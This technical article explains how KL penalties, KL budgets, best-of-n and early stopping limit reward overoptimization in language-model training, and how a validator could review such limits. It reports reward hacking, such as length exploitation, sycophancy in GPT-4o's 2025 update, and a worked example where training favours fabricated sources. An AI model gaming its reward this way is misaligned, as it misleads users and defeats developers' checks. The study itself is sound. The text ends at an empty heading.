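# KL Penalties and Optimization Budgets as Reviewable Limits on Proxy Optimization

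## What is being limited, and what would make the limit reviewable?

Developers of AI chatbots and agents usually finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring rule rates it, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Nobody can write "helpful, honest and safe" as a formula, so developers use a score they can compute as a stand-in, and the model gets better at earning that score. If training optimizes the score hard enough, a higher score no longer means that the model is closer to the goal. KL penalties, KL budgets and early stopping are the common ways to limit this optimization. Each rests on the assumption that training up to some point does more good than harm, which an independent reviewer could in principle check.

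In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout. Its account describes the training signals and the tests that missed the flattery, but gives no figure for how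 far training had moved the model.

### The score and what it stands for

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the outputs, which for a language model is the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the true reward is what the developer wants. The proxy may come from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, or from another AI that judges responses. For open-ended conversation, it often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model of these choices, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one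 point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The reward model is trained to make its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

The scores therefore pick up the raters' habits, good and bad. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the job better. This happens partly because raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that some of the link between length and score is justified, because a longer answer can tell the reader more, and cites evidence that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or word fragments). Sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with a mistaken user, is harder to justify and still common. *One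 Bias After Another* (2026) reports statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it covers, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

The reward error of an output is its proxy reward minus its true reward. Reward errors do not necessarily make training harmful, since raising a crude score can still raise the true reward. Limits address overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

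Observing overoptimization requires a measure of true reward, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized a smaller model's score while tracking the large model's score, called the gold reward. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, which is why it makes sense to limit optimization rather than forbid it.

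### Measuring drift in nats

A limit on how far a model drifts during training must specify a reference model and a measure of drift from it. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The measure is usually the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the expected log ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, over the trained model's outputs.

Take one prompt and sort the possible responses into two kinds, flattering and plain. Suppose the reference model flatters 10% of the time and the trained model flatters 50% of the time. For each kind, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then average the results using the new probabilities:

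0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 ≈ 0.51 nats

The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.72) in probability. If training continued until the model always flattered, the divergence would reach log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3 nats. The divergence over whole responses is at least as large as the two-bin figure, because sorting responses into two bins leaves out any change within a bin.

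The order of the two models matters. If the average runs over the reference model's outputs instead, the same change comes to 0.37 nats. The usual order penalizes adding new responses much more than dropping old ones. The divergence is infinite if the trained model can give a response that the reference model never could. If the trained model drops responses that made up half of the reference model's output, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.69 nats. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that the penalty should keep the model within the range of things the reference model would produce, and so reduce overoptimization, drift in language and the forgetting of earlier abilities.

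A figure in nats also needs to specify whether it is per token, per response or per episode. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. For an agent, the natural unit is often the episode, one complete attempt at a task, and an episode with forty such responses comes to 200 nats. (Text from tools or users adds nothing directly, provided that the tools and users respond to the same actions in the same way whichever model is running.) So a training log that shows "KL 0.01" and a paper that reports a KL of 5 may describe the same amount of drift.

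The choice of unit can change the training as well as how divergence is recorded. According to the derivation in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), when the penalty applies to the divergence of the whole response, each token's penalty includes the divergence of all the tokens after it. A token-level penalty includes only the divergence at that token. Two developers who both report "a KL penalty" may therefore have penalized different quantities.

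Developers average the KL divergence over prompts, so a reported average of 5 nats could come from no drift on nineteen prompts out of twenty and 100 nats on the twentieth. They also estimate the divergence from sampled responses because, as Shah and colleagues note, nobody can sum over every possible response.

### Four places to set the limit

The most common limit is the KL penalty. Training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token. The penalty subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence, but it doesn't cap the divergence. A model that can gain many points per nat will still drift far, and if the developers double the scale of the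 reward, the same β restrains the model half as much.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this price does to a single bad habit, agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assumed that training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective. When the pressure is light, the habit's frequency changes by approximately

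(1/β) × p × (1 − p) × gap

where p is the reference model's rate of agreement and the gap is the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. With a rate of 10%, a gap of one point and β = 2, the rate rises by about 4.5 percentage points. Halving β roughly doubles the rise. A gap of zero gives no rise to first order, and a reference model that almost never agrees with false beliefs hardly moves. The bias comes from the reward, and the coefficient governs how much of it reaches the model's behaviour. Under stronger pressure the average gap stops being a safe guide, because a few rare responses with extremely high scores can dominate and even reverse the direction of the change.

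Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, so a larger β in their paper means more optimization. A reader who finds "β = 0.1" in a document can't interpret it without knowing the convention and the scale of the reward.

A KL budget directly limits how far the model drifts. The developers state a maximum K, in nats per response or per episode, and stop training or discard the model if the measured divergence exceeds it. A softer version sets a target and adjusts β during training, raising it when the divergence is above the target and lowering it when the divergence is below. Such a target is a budget only if exceeding it has a consequence.

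Developers can also cap the number of training steps. This limit is the easiest to enforce, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the drift per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the algorithm. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty. Adding the penalty in those experiments had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

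Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone. For each prompt the system draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all with the proxy and returns the one with the highest score. The limit is n. More candidates mean a more extreme selection, and the selected responses follow a distribution that has drifted from the reference model even though no training took place. Researchers have long computed that drift as

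KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 nats at n = 60,000, the two ranges that Gao and colleagues explored.

The formula is in general an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved this and gave a simple counterexample to the claim of equality. Let the model answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the reward favour 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n grows, the result can do no more than turn a fair coin into a certain 1, and that change costs log 2. Working the example through gives:

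| n | Formula (nats) | Actual KL for the coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

The gap between the formula and the true divergence comes from repeated answers. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 1,000, that requires every response to have a probability far below one in a million. Long free-form answers will often be that rare, unlike yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Because the formula never understates the divergence, a cap on n guarantees a cap on KL for every prompt, without any measurement.

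A budget in nats does not carry over from one method to another, because the same number of nats can bring different exposure to the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it, and they advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

### What a bank validator examines

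Banks have long had a way to question numbers of this kind. They use quantitative models to estimate things such as credit losses, and people who did not build a model examine it. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued new guidance on this practice, numbered SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), states that SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance.

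The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, includes conceptual soundness as one component of validation. A validator assesses and documents the model's construction, its developers' tests, and its design, including key choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and data selection. The validator weighs "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence". A theoretical argument may matter for some models, while for others the guidance considers interpretability measures or comparison with other models more practical. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring are separate components. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed.

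To assess the conceptual soundness of a training limit, a reviewer would ask why the developers chose its reference model, unit and number, what they assumed about the reward's errors, and what happened in runs with other settings. Outcomes analysis of a finished chatbot could not replace those questions. GPT-4o mostly passed the behavioural tests run before its release.

The guidance can apply here only by analogy, because it sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3). A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, although regulators may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin, announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

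The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners on 4 November. In a footnote, the OCC confirmed that the April principles apply to non-generative, non-agentic models and called the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reads the framework as creating no new expectations for banks and notes that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for AI.

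A bank that buys a chatbot would also have difficulty validating its KL budget. That would require access to the developer's training runs, which a customer seldom has, and the April guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology.

### From a setting to an assumption

β, K, the number of steps and n are hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose for a training run. Developers record most of them only as numbers. A validator cannot test "β = 0.05" because no observation could show it to be wrong.

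Suppose the developers wrote instead that training stops when the divergence from the model before reinforcement learning reaches 8 nats per response, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. A validator can recompute that number. The developers might have chosen it because human ratings kept improving until about 12 nats in pilot runs with the same reward model, and they wanted a margin. Their evidence would be the pilot curves, the ratings, and the runs at looser and tighter limits. They would also state that the assumption behind the limit fails if the reward model or the mix of reward signals changes, if the prompts in use differ from those in the pilot, or if some of the highest-scoring responses turn out to have enormous reward errors. These figures are invented, and choosing a defensible budget is a harder problem, but a reviewer could challenge each part of this statement.

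Much of the statement's usefulness comes from its failure condition. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed the mix of reward signals by adding thumbs-up data. Under a statement like this one, that change would have voided the old limit on the day the data entered training, whatever the evaluations showed, and the developers would have had to give the validator new curves.

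## What does a KL penalty do, and how much reward can a given amount of KL buy?

A validator can recompute a limit in nats, but many developers set only β. To find how many nats a given β allows, a reviewer first needs to know which model maximizes the penalized objective, and there is an exact formula for that model.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the proxy reward. Training maximizes the average of r under q, minus β × KL(q, p). The best possible q is

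q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. In other words, multiply each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels p and leaves

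objective = β log Z − β × KL(q, q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. The identity also implies, as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, that a model whose training stops before it reaches q* falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from q*.

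The formula does not include true reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher on the proxy, then at β = 0.5 the higher scorer becomes 7.4 times as likely, whether the extra point came from correctness or length. The only other factor is the reference probability, which reflects how typical a response is rather than its quality.

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways: adequately, well, or with fabricated sources that look like thorough research. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The formula gives:

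| | Adequate | Good | Fabricated | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| β = 1 | 58.8% | 39.7% | 1.5% | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 29.9% | 55.0% | 15.1% | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

At β = 1, the policy shifts mostly from adequate answers to good ones, and true reward rises. Halving β squares the factor by which the odds between any two responses change, so the odds of the fabricated answer against the adequate one grow by a factor of 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. True reward peaks at a KL of about 0.16 nats and returns to its starting value by about 0.49 nats. The proxy reward rises smoothly past both points.

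This proxy would do well in ordinary testing. It agrees exactly with the true reward on 999 of every 1,000 responses from the reference model, and its mean squared error is only 0.064. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that would reveal the problem, an exponentially weighted average of the squared error over the reference model's responses. With no weighting, this average equals the mean squared error. As the weighting increases, it approaches the largest squared error on any response, here 64.

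### Why β is not a budget

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every proxy reward in the example at β = 1 gives the bottom row of the table, where the KL is more than seven times as large.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this ratio, the reward gap between two responses divided by β, the sharpness factor. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.001, the factor is 1,000. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^1000, a number with 435 digits, so the penalty has practically no effect on the optimal pass rate. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200, varying both the reward gap and β. Runs with larger factors levelled off markedly earlier, while those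 with smaller factors learned more slowly and had lower final accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the ratio as the cause of these differences. Practical algorithms also normalize and clip their updates, so they need not reach the formula's optimum.

With a right-or-wrong checker, the exact optimum's KL from the reference model is at most log(1/pass rate), where the pass rate is the reference model's. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the limit is 1.6 nats. A model reaches this limit by dropping the reference model's wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions, though a real network may be unable to do this exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, among imperfect models, a weak penalty favours a higher pass rate almost regardless of KL. At β = 0.001, an improvement of 0.9 percentage points outweighs almost 9 nats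 of extra KL. The paper predicts that training will tend towards a few valid answers, losing the variety that the penalty is meant to preserve. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, even the exact optimum tends to be concentrated on a narrow set of answers.

Standardizing the rewards makes β easier to interpret, but it doesn't determine how much KL a run will use. In an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scaled the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. This gave β a fixed meaning, in standard deviations of reward per nat, but runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL. The shortfall identity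 offers one possible reason. At β = 0.03, a model whose KL divergence from the optimum is 10 nats falls only 0.3 points short of the best objective value, so closing the gap would improve the objective very little. Model size also matters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably while using only a small amount of KL, and concludes that effective KL budgets vary with scale.

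Some developers also replace the reference model with the current model at intervals during training. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if every round reaches its optimum, i rounds give the same result as using β/i with the original reference model. Developers have a reason to reset the reference, since resets beat an equivalent schedule of falling β in that paper's experiments. But the logged β never changes, and the KL from the latest reference can stay small while the drift from the original model keeps growing, so a budget for the whole run has to measure drift from the original model.

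### From a penalty to a cap

Developers can instead cap the KL at K and maximize proxy reward within that cap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the solution, which has the same form as q*, with β set to whatever value makes the KL equal K. Unless all responses score the same, lowering β always raises the KL of the optimum, so each achievable K corresponds to exactly one β. In the three-response example, a cap of 1.02 nats and a penalty of β = 0.5 produce the same model. The largest possible KL in that example is 6.9 nats, at which the model always fabricates, so a higher cap would have no effect.

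The conversion depends on the whole distribution of scores, so β alone is not enough to do it. At the optimum, the slope of the curve of proxy reward against KL equals β, so a little more drift would add proxy reward at a rate of β points per nat.

Mroueh's cap applies to the average KL over prompts, so the same β applies to every prompt. For small changes in the policy, the KL on a prompt is roughly the variance of its proxy scores divided by 2β², so a prompt whose scores have twice the standard deviation has about four times the KL. An average cap therefore allows the most drift on prompts where proxy scores vary most between responses, whether or not those scores are accurate.

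Ziegler and colleagues wanted runs they could compare, so in some experiments they adjusted β to steer towards a target KL. Their controller works as follows:

1. Measure the current KL, subtract the target and divide by the target.
2. Limit the result to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 plus one tenth of that number.

With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 10, the relative error is 0.25. The controller caps this error at 0.2 and raises β by 2%, the maximum per update. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. The team set targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so the higher target allowed about 0.4 nats per token. For summaries, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

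An adaptive controller of this kind can let a run overshoot its KL target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes one such run, starting from β = 0.05, in which the reward began to fall partway through. The model had already drifted so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. A validator should therefore ask for the run's highest KL as well as its target.

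### The penalty as a claim about evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that q* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each response, and q* is the posterior. To derive this, they set β = 1, assume rewards are never positive, and treat exp(r) as the probability that a given response is optimal. The penalized objective is then a lower bound on the log probability that a response drawn from the reference model is optimal. Maximizing this bound is a form of variational inference, which brings the trained model as close as possible to the posterior.

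On this view, the penalty does more than guard against bad rewards. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want this from a language model, even if the reward were perfect.

The Bayesian reading also gives reviewers a way to question the choice of β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response scores three points higher than another, raters prefer it at odds of about 20 to 1. Training at β = 1 multiplies the odds between the two responses by the same factor of 20, which counts the score once as evidence. Training at β = 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power, as if ten independent comparisons had each provided evidence of that strength. But the scores come from a single reward model, so counting them ten times does not average out its mistakes.

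Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which would include β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds when developers use early stopping instead of an explicit penalty, though it regards such limiting results as only suggestive of practice in any case. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view does not explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL in Anthropic's early training runs. A separate argument offers a possible explanation for the square root.

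### The square-root law

The shortest proof is in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study of how much KL a given quantity of preference data can support. Let μ be the average proxy reward of the reference model's responses. The premise is that some number σ satisfies, for every t,

average of exp(t(r − μ)) under the reference model ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

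A Gaussian (bell-curve) reward meets this condition exactly, with σ equal to its standard deviation. Any reward that meets it for some σ is called sub-Gaussian, and its extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's or rarer.

The proof begins with the entropy inequality. For any function f and any model q,

average of f under q ≤ KL(q, p) + log(average of exp(f) under p)

This follows from the identity for the penalized objective. When f is the reward and β is 1, the objective can't exceed log Z.

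Next, choose f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the gain, meaning the trained model's average proxy reward minus μ. The KL is at most K, and the premise limits the last term to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the last step is to pick the t that makes the right side smallest. Its derivative, −K/t² + σ²/2, is zero at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and the bound is

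gain ≤ σ√(2K)

With a KL of 0.5 nats, the average proxy reward can rise by at most 1σ. The limit is 2σ for 2 nats and 4σ for 8 nats. Mroueh proves the same bound and stresses that no algorithm can exceed it. The bound also applies to best-of-n, with log n − (n − 1)/n in place of K. For n = 1,000 the limit is 3.44σ, and the best of 1,000 Gaussian draws averages about 3.24σ.

For a Gaussian reward, the penalized optimum reaches the limit exactly, gaining σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). This is the one case with a simple conversion between β and K. If Ziegler and colleagues' standardized scores had been Gaussian on every prompt, β = 0.1 would correspond to 50 nats and β = 0.03 to about 556. The Gaussian shape is unlikely to hold that far into the tail, and a run may stop well before its optimum, so these figures are a poor guide to how far their models drifted. Real training can also gain less per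 nat than the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, the team estimated the best reward available at each KL by reweighting samples from the reference model. After 2 million training episodes, their models' reward was significantly below this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

The premise excludes heavy tails. If the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference model, the average of exp(t(r − μ)) is infinite for every positive t, and the inequality gives no finite limit. A KL penalty can fail outright in this case. Mroueh also covers an intermediate class of rewards, called sub-gamma, where the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, with c depending on the tail.

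Rewards with a fixed range always satisfy the square-root law's assumption about tails. Aminian and colleagues give the limit as R√(K/2) for rewards between 0 and R, so an automatic checker that scores 0 or 1 needs no further assumption. Mroueh notes that learned reward models are usually designed without a bound on the score, so developers who rely on the law for such a model should give the validator evidence about its tails.

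They also need the right σ, which can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the three-response example, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the reference model. Using that as σ gives a limit of 0.58 on the gain at 1.02 nats, but the actual gain is 0.80. The smallest σ that satisfies the premise is about 0.75, which gives a limit of 1.08. The difference between the two values of σ comes almost entirely from the fabricated answer, and a validator who draws 500 responses from the reference model has about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

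### From proxy reward to true reward

A ceiling on proxy reward does not directly protect true reward. The change in true reward is the change in proxy reward minus the change in average reward error. At β = 0.5 in the example, proxy reward rises by 0.80 and the average error by 1.20, so true reward falls by 0.40.

Mroueh carries the ceiling over to true reward by subtracting a term for overestimation. The term is a soft maximum of the reward error, measured relative to its average under the reference model. It runs over the outputs of a hypothetical model, the one that the same penalty would produce if training used the true reward. Mroueh then assumes that this term is at least δ times the hypothetical model's KL from the reference model, for some positive δ. Under that assumption,

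true gain ≤ σ√(2 × KL of the trained model) − δ × (KL of the hypothetical model)

The assumption means that the proxy overestimates reward by more as a model moves away from the reference model, on which the developers trained the proxy. Mroueh offers the result to explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. It includes the terms needed to produce such a fall, a square-root rise and a growing deduction. But the deduction depends on a model that nobody can train, and δ is unknown without access to the true reward.

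The result is also only an upper limit on improvement, and it can be very loose. In the example at β = 0.5, Mroueh's more general inequality, which subtracts the overestimation term from the actual proxy gain, allows true reward to rise by up to 0.73, but true reward falls by 0.40. The limit is loose because the hypothetical model almost never fabricates, so the worst error has little effect on the calculation.

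For best-of-n, Mroueh's argument also bounds the gap between the true gain and the proxy gain. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response, the gap is at most 2ε times the share of probability that selection moves between responses. That share is at most 25% for n = 2 and about 99% for n = 1,000. The bound weakens as ε grows, and ε must cover the proxy's largest error on any response the reference model could give, which is 8 in the example.

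Mroueh's version of the square-root law holds for any reward function and limits falls in reward as well as rises. Applied to the true reward, it would mean that a model within K nats of the reference model can't lose more than σ√(2K) of true reward, however bad the proxy is. In the example, σ would be about 1.4 for falls in true reward, which limits the loss at 1.02 nats to about 2.0. A safety budget needs this kind of guarantee, but to use it developers would have to know how often the reference model gives very harmful responses and how harmful they are. Mroueh acknowledges that such information about the true reward is not available.

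## What happens to true reward as the proxy is optimized harder?

Guarantees about true reward depend on facts that developers rarely know, so researchers run experiments with a measurable stand-in for true reward. Many teams have copied the gold-reward experiment by Gao and colleagues.

### The gold-reward experiment

The team started from GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They used the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher scorer as preferred, and kept 10% for validation. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team optimized against them by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They set the starting model's average gold reward to zero and scaled gold reward to a variance of one.

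These conditions are easy for a proxy because the labels contain no noise and the gold and proxy models share an architecture. Human raters, by contrast, disagree with each other and sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

The rise and fall of gold reward is clear only in averages over many prompts. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, best-of-n returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it returned an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

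### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β are constants fitted to a particular curve. This β describes how quickly the benefit wears off and is unrelated to the penalty coefficient, which is also written β.

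Neither formula comes from a theory. The best-of-n formula has better evidence, because the team proposed it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. The team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

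The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, the derivative of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β times that distance.

If a developer misses the peak, so that d is s times its peak value, the share of the peak gain that remains is s(2 − s) for best-of-n and s(1 − log s) for reinforcement learning. Doubling the KL from its value at the peak multiplies d by √2, which leaves 83% of the peak gain for best-of-n and 92% for reinforcement learning.

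| KL relative to the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The true-reward curves are fairly flat near their peaks, so a budget of half the KL at which true reward peaks reduces average quality only slightly and leaves room for error. The amount of room depends on whether the developer controls the number of candidates or the number of training steps. If best-of-n peaks at n = 100, doubling the KL takes about 3,750 candidates, too many to use by accident. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that has reached the peak doubles its KL after only 41% more steps.

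Predicting the reinforcement learning peak from a fit is much riskier than reading it off a measured curve, because the formula for the peak is exponential in α/β. Suppose, for illustration, that α/β is 3, which puts the peak KL at about 55 nats. If the true β is 10% lower than the fitted one, the peak nearly doubles, to about 106 nats. The same error raises a best-of-n peak by only 23%. A validator should be wary of a budget that rests on an extrapolated peak, and ask whether the developers have measured gold reward on both sides of it.

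### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold reward. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak formula then implies that a larger reward model mainly lets optimization go further before gold reward starts to fall.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Developers who justify a budget by the size of their preference data should therefore count distinct comparisons.

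Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization, having started from a better position. These results suggest that developers might be able to set a KL budget on a small pilot model and reuse it on a larger one with the same reward model, but only two policy sizes were tested.

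### Two warnings about KL

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for similar results, so a KL budget set for best-of-n does not carry over to it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by earlier steps. Some of that change may be unrelated to reward and add KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two rewards at first and reached a higher gold reward in the end.

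The team also trained with several KL penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy that each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run, but their gold reward was no better. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. The penalty made the drift level off sooner, so its effect on gold reward was like that of early stopping.

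This makes sense because the formula for the penalized optimum doesn't include true reward. On this evidence, reporting a penalty gives a validator no more assurance than reporting that an unpenalized run was stopped at the same KL.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slowed the drift too, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why. The result is therefore weak evidence that penalties never help, but it is a reason to ask developers for their own curves at several penalty coefficients.

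### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model partway through. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and assume that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

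d(α − β log d + β log k)

For k rounds, the extra term is βd log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, three rounds would give about 2.1 times the gain of one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The formula has no such limit, so at least one of its assumptions seems to fail after a few rounds.

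### Overoptimization without a reward model

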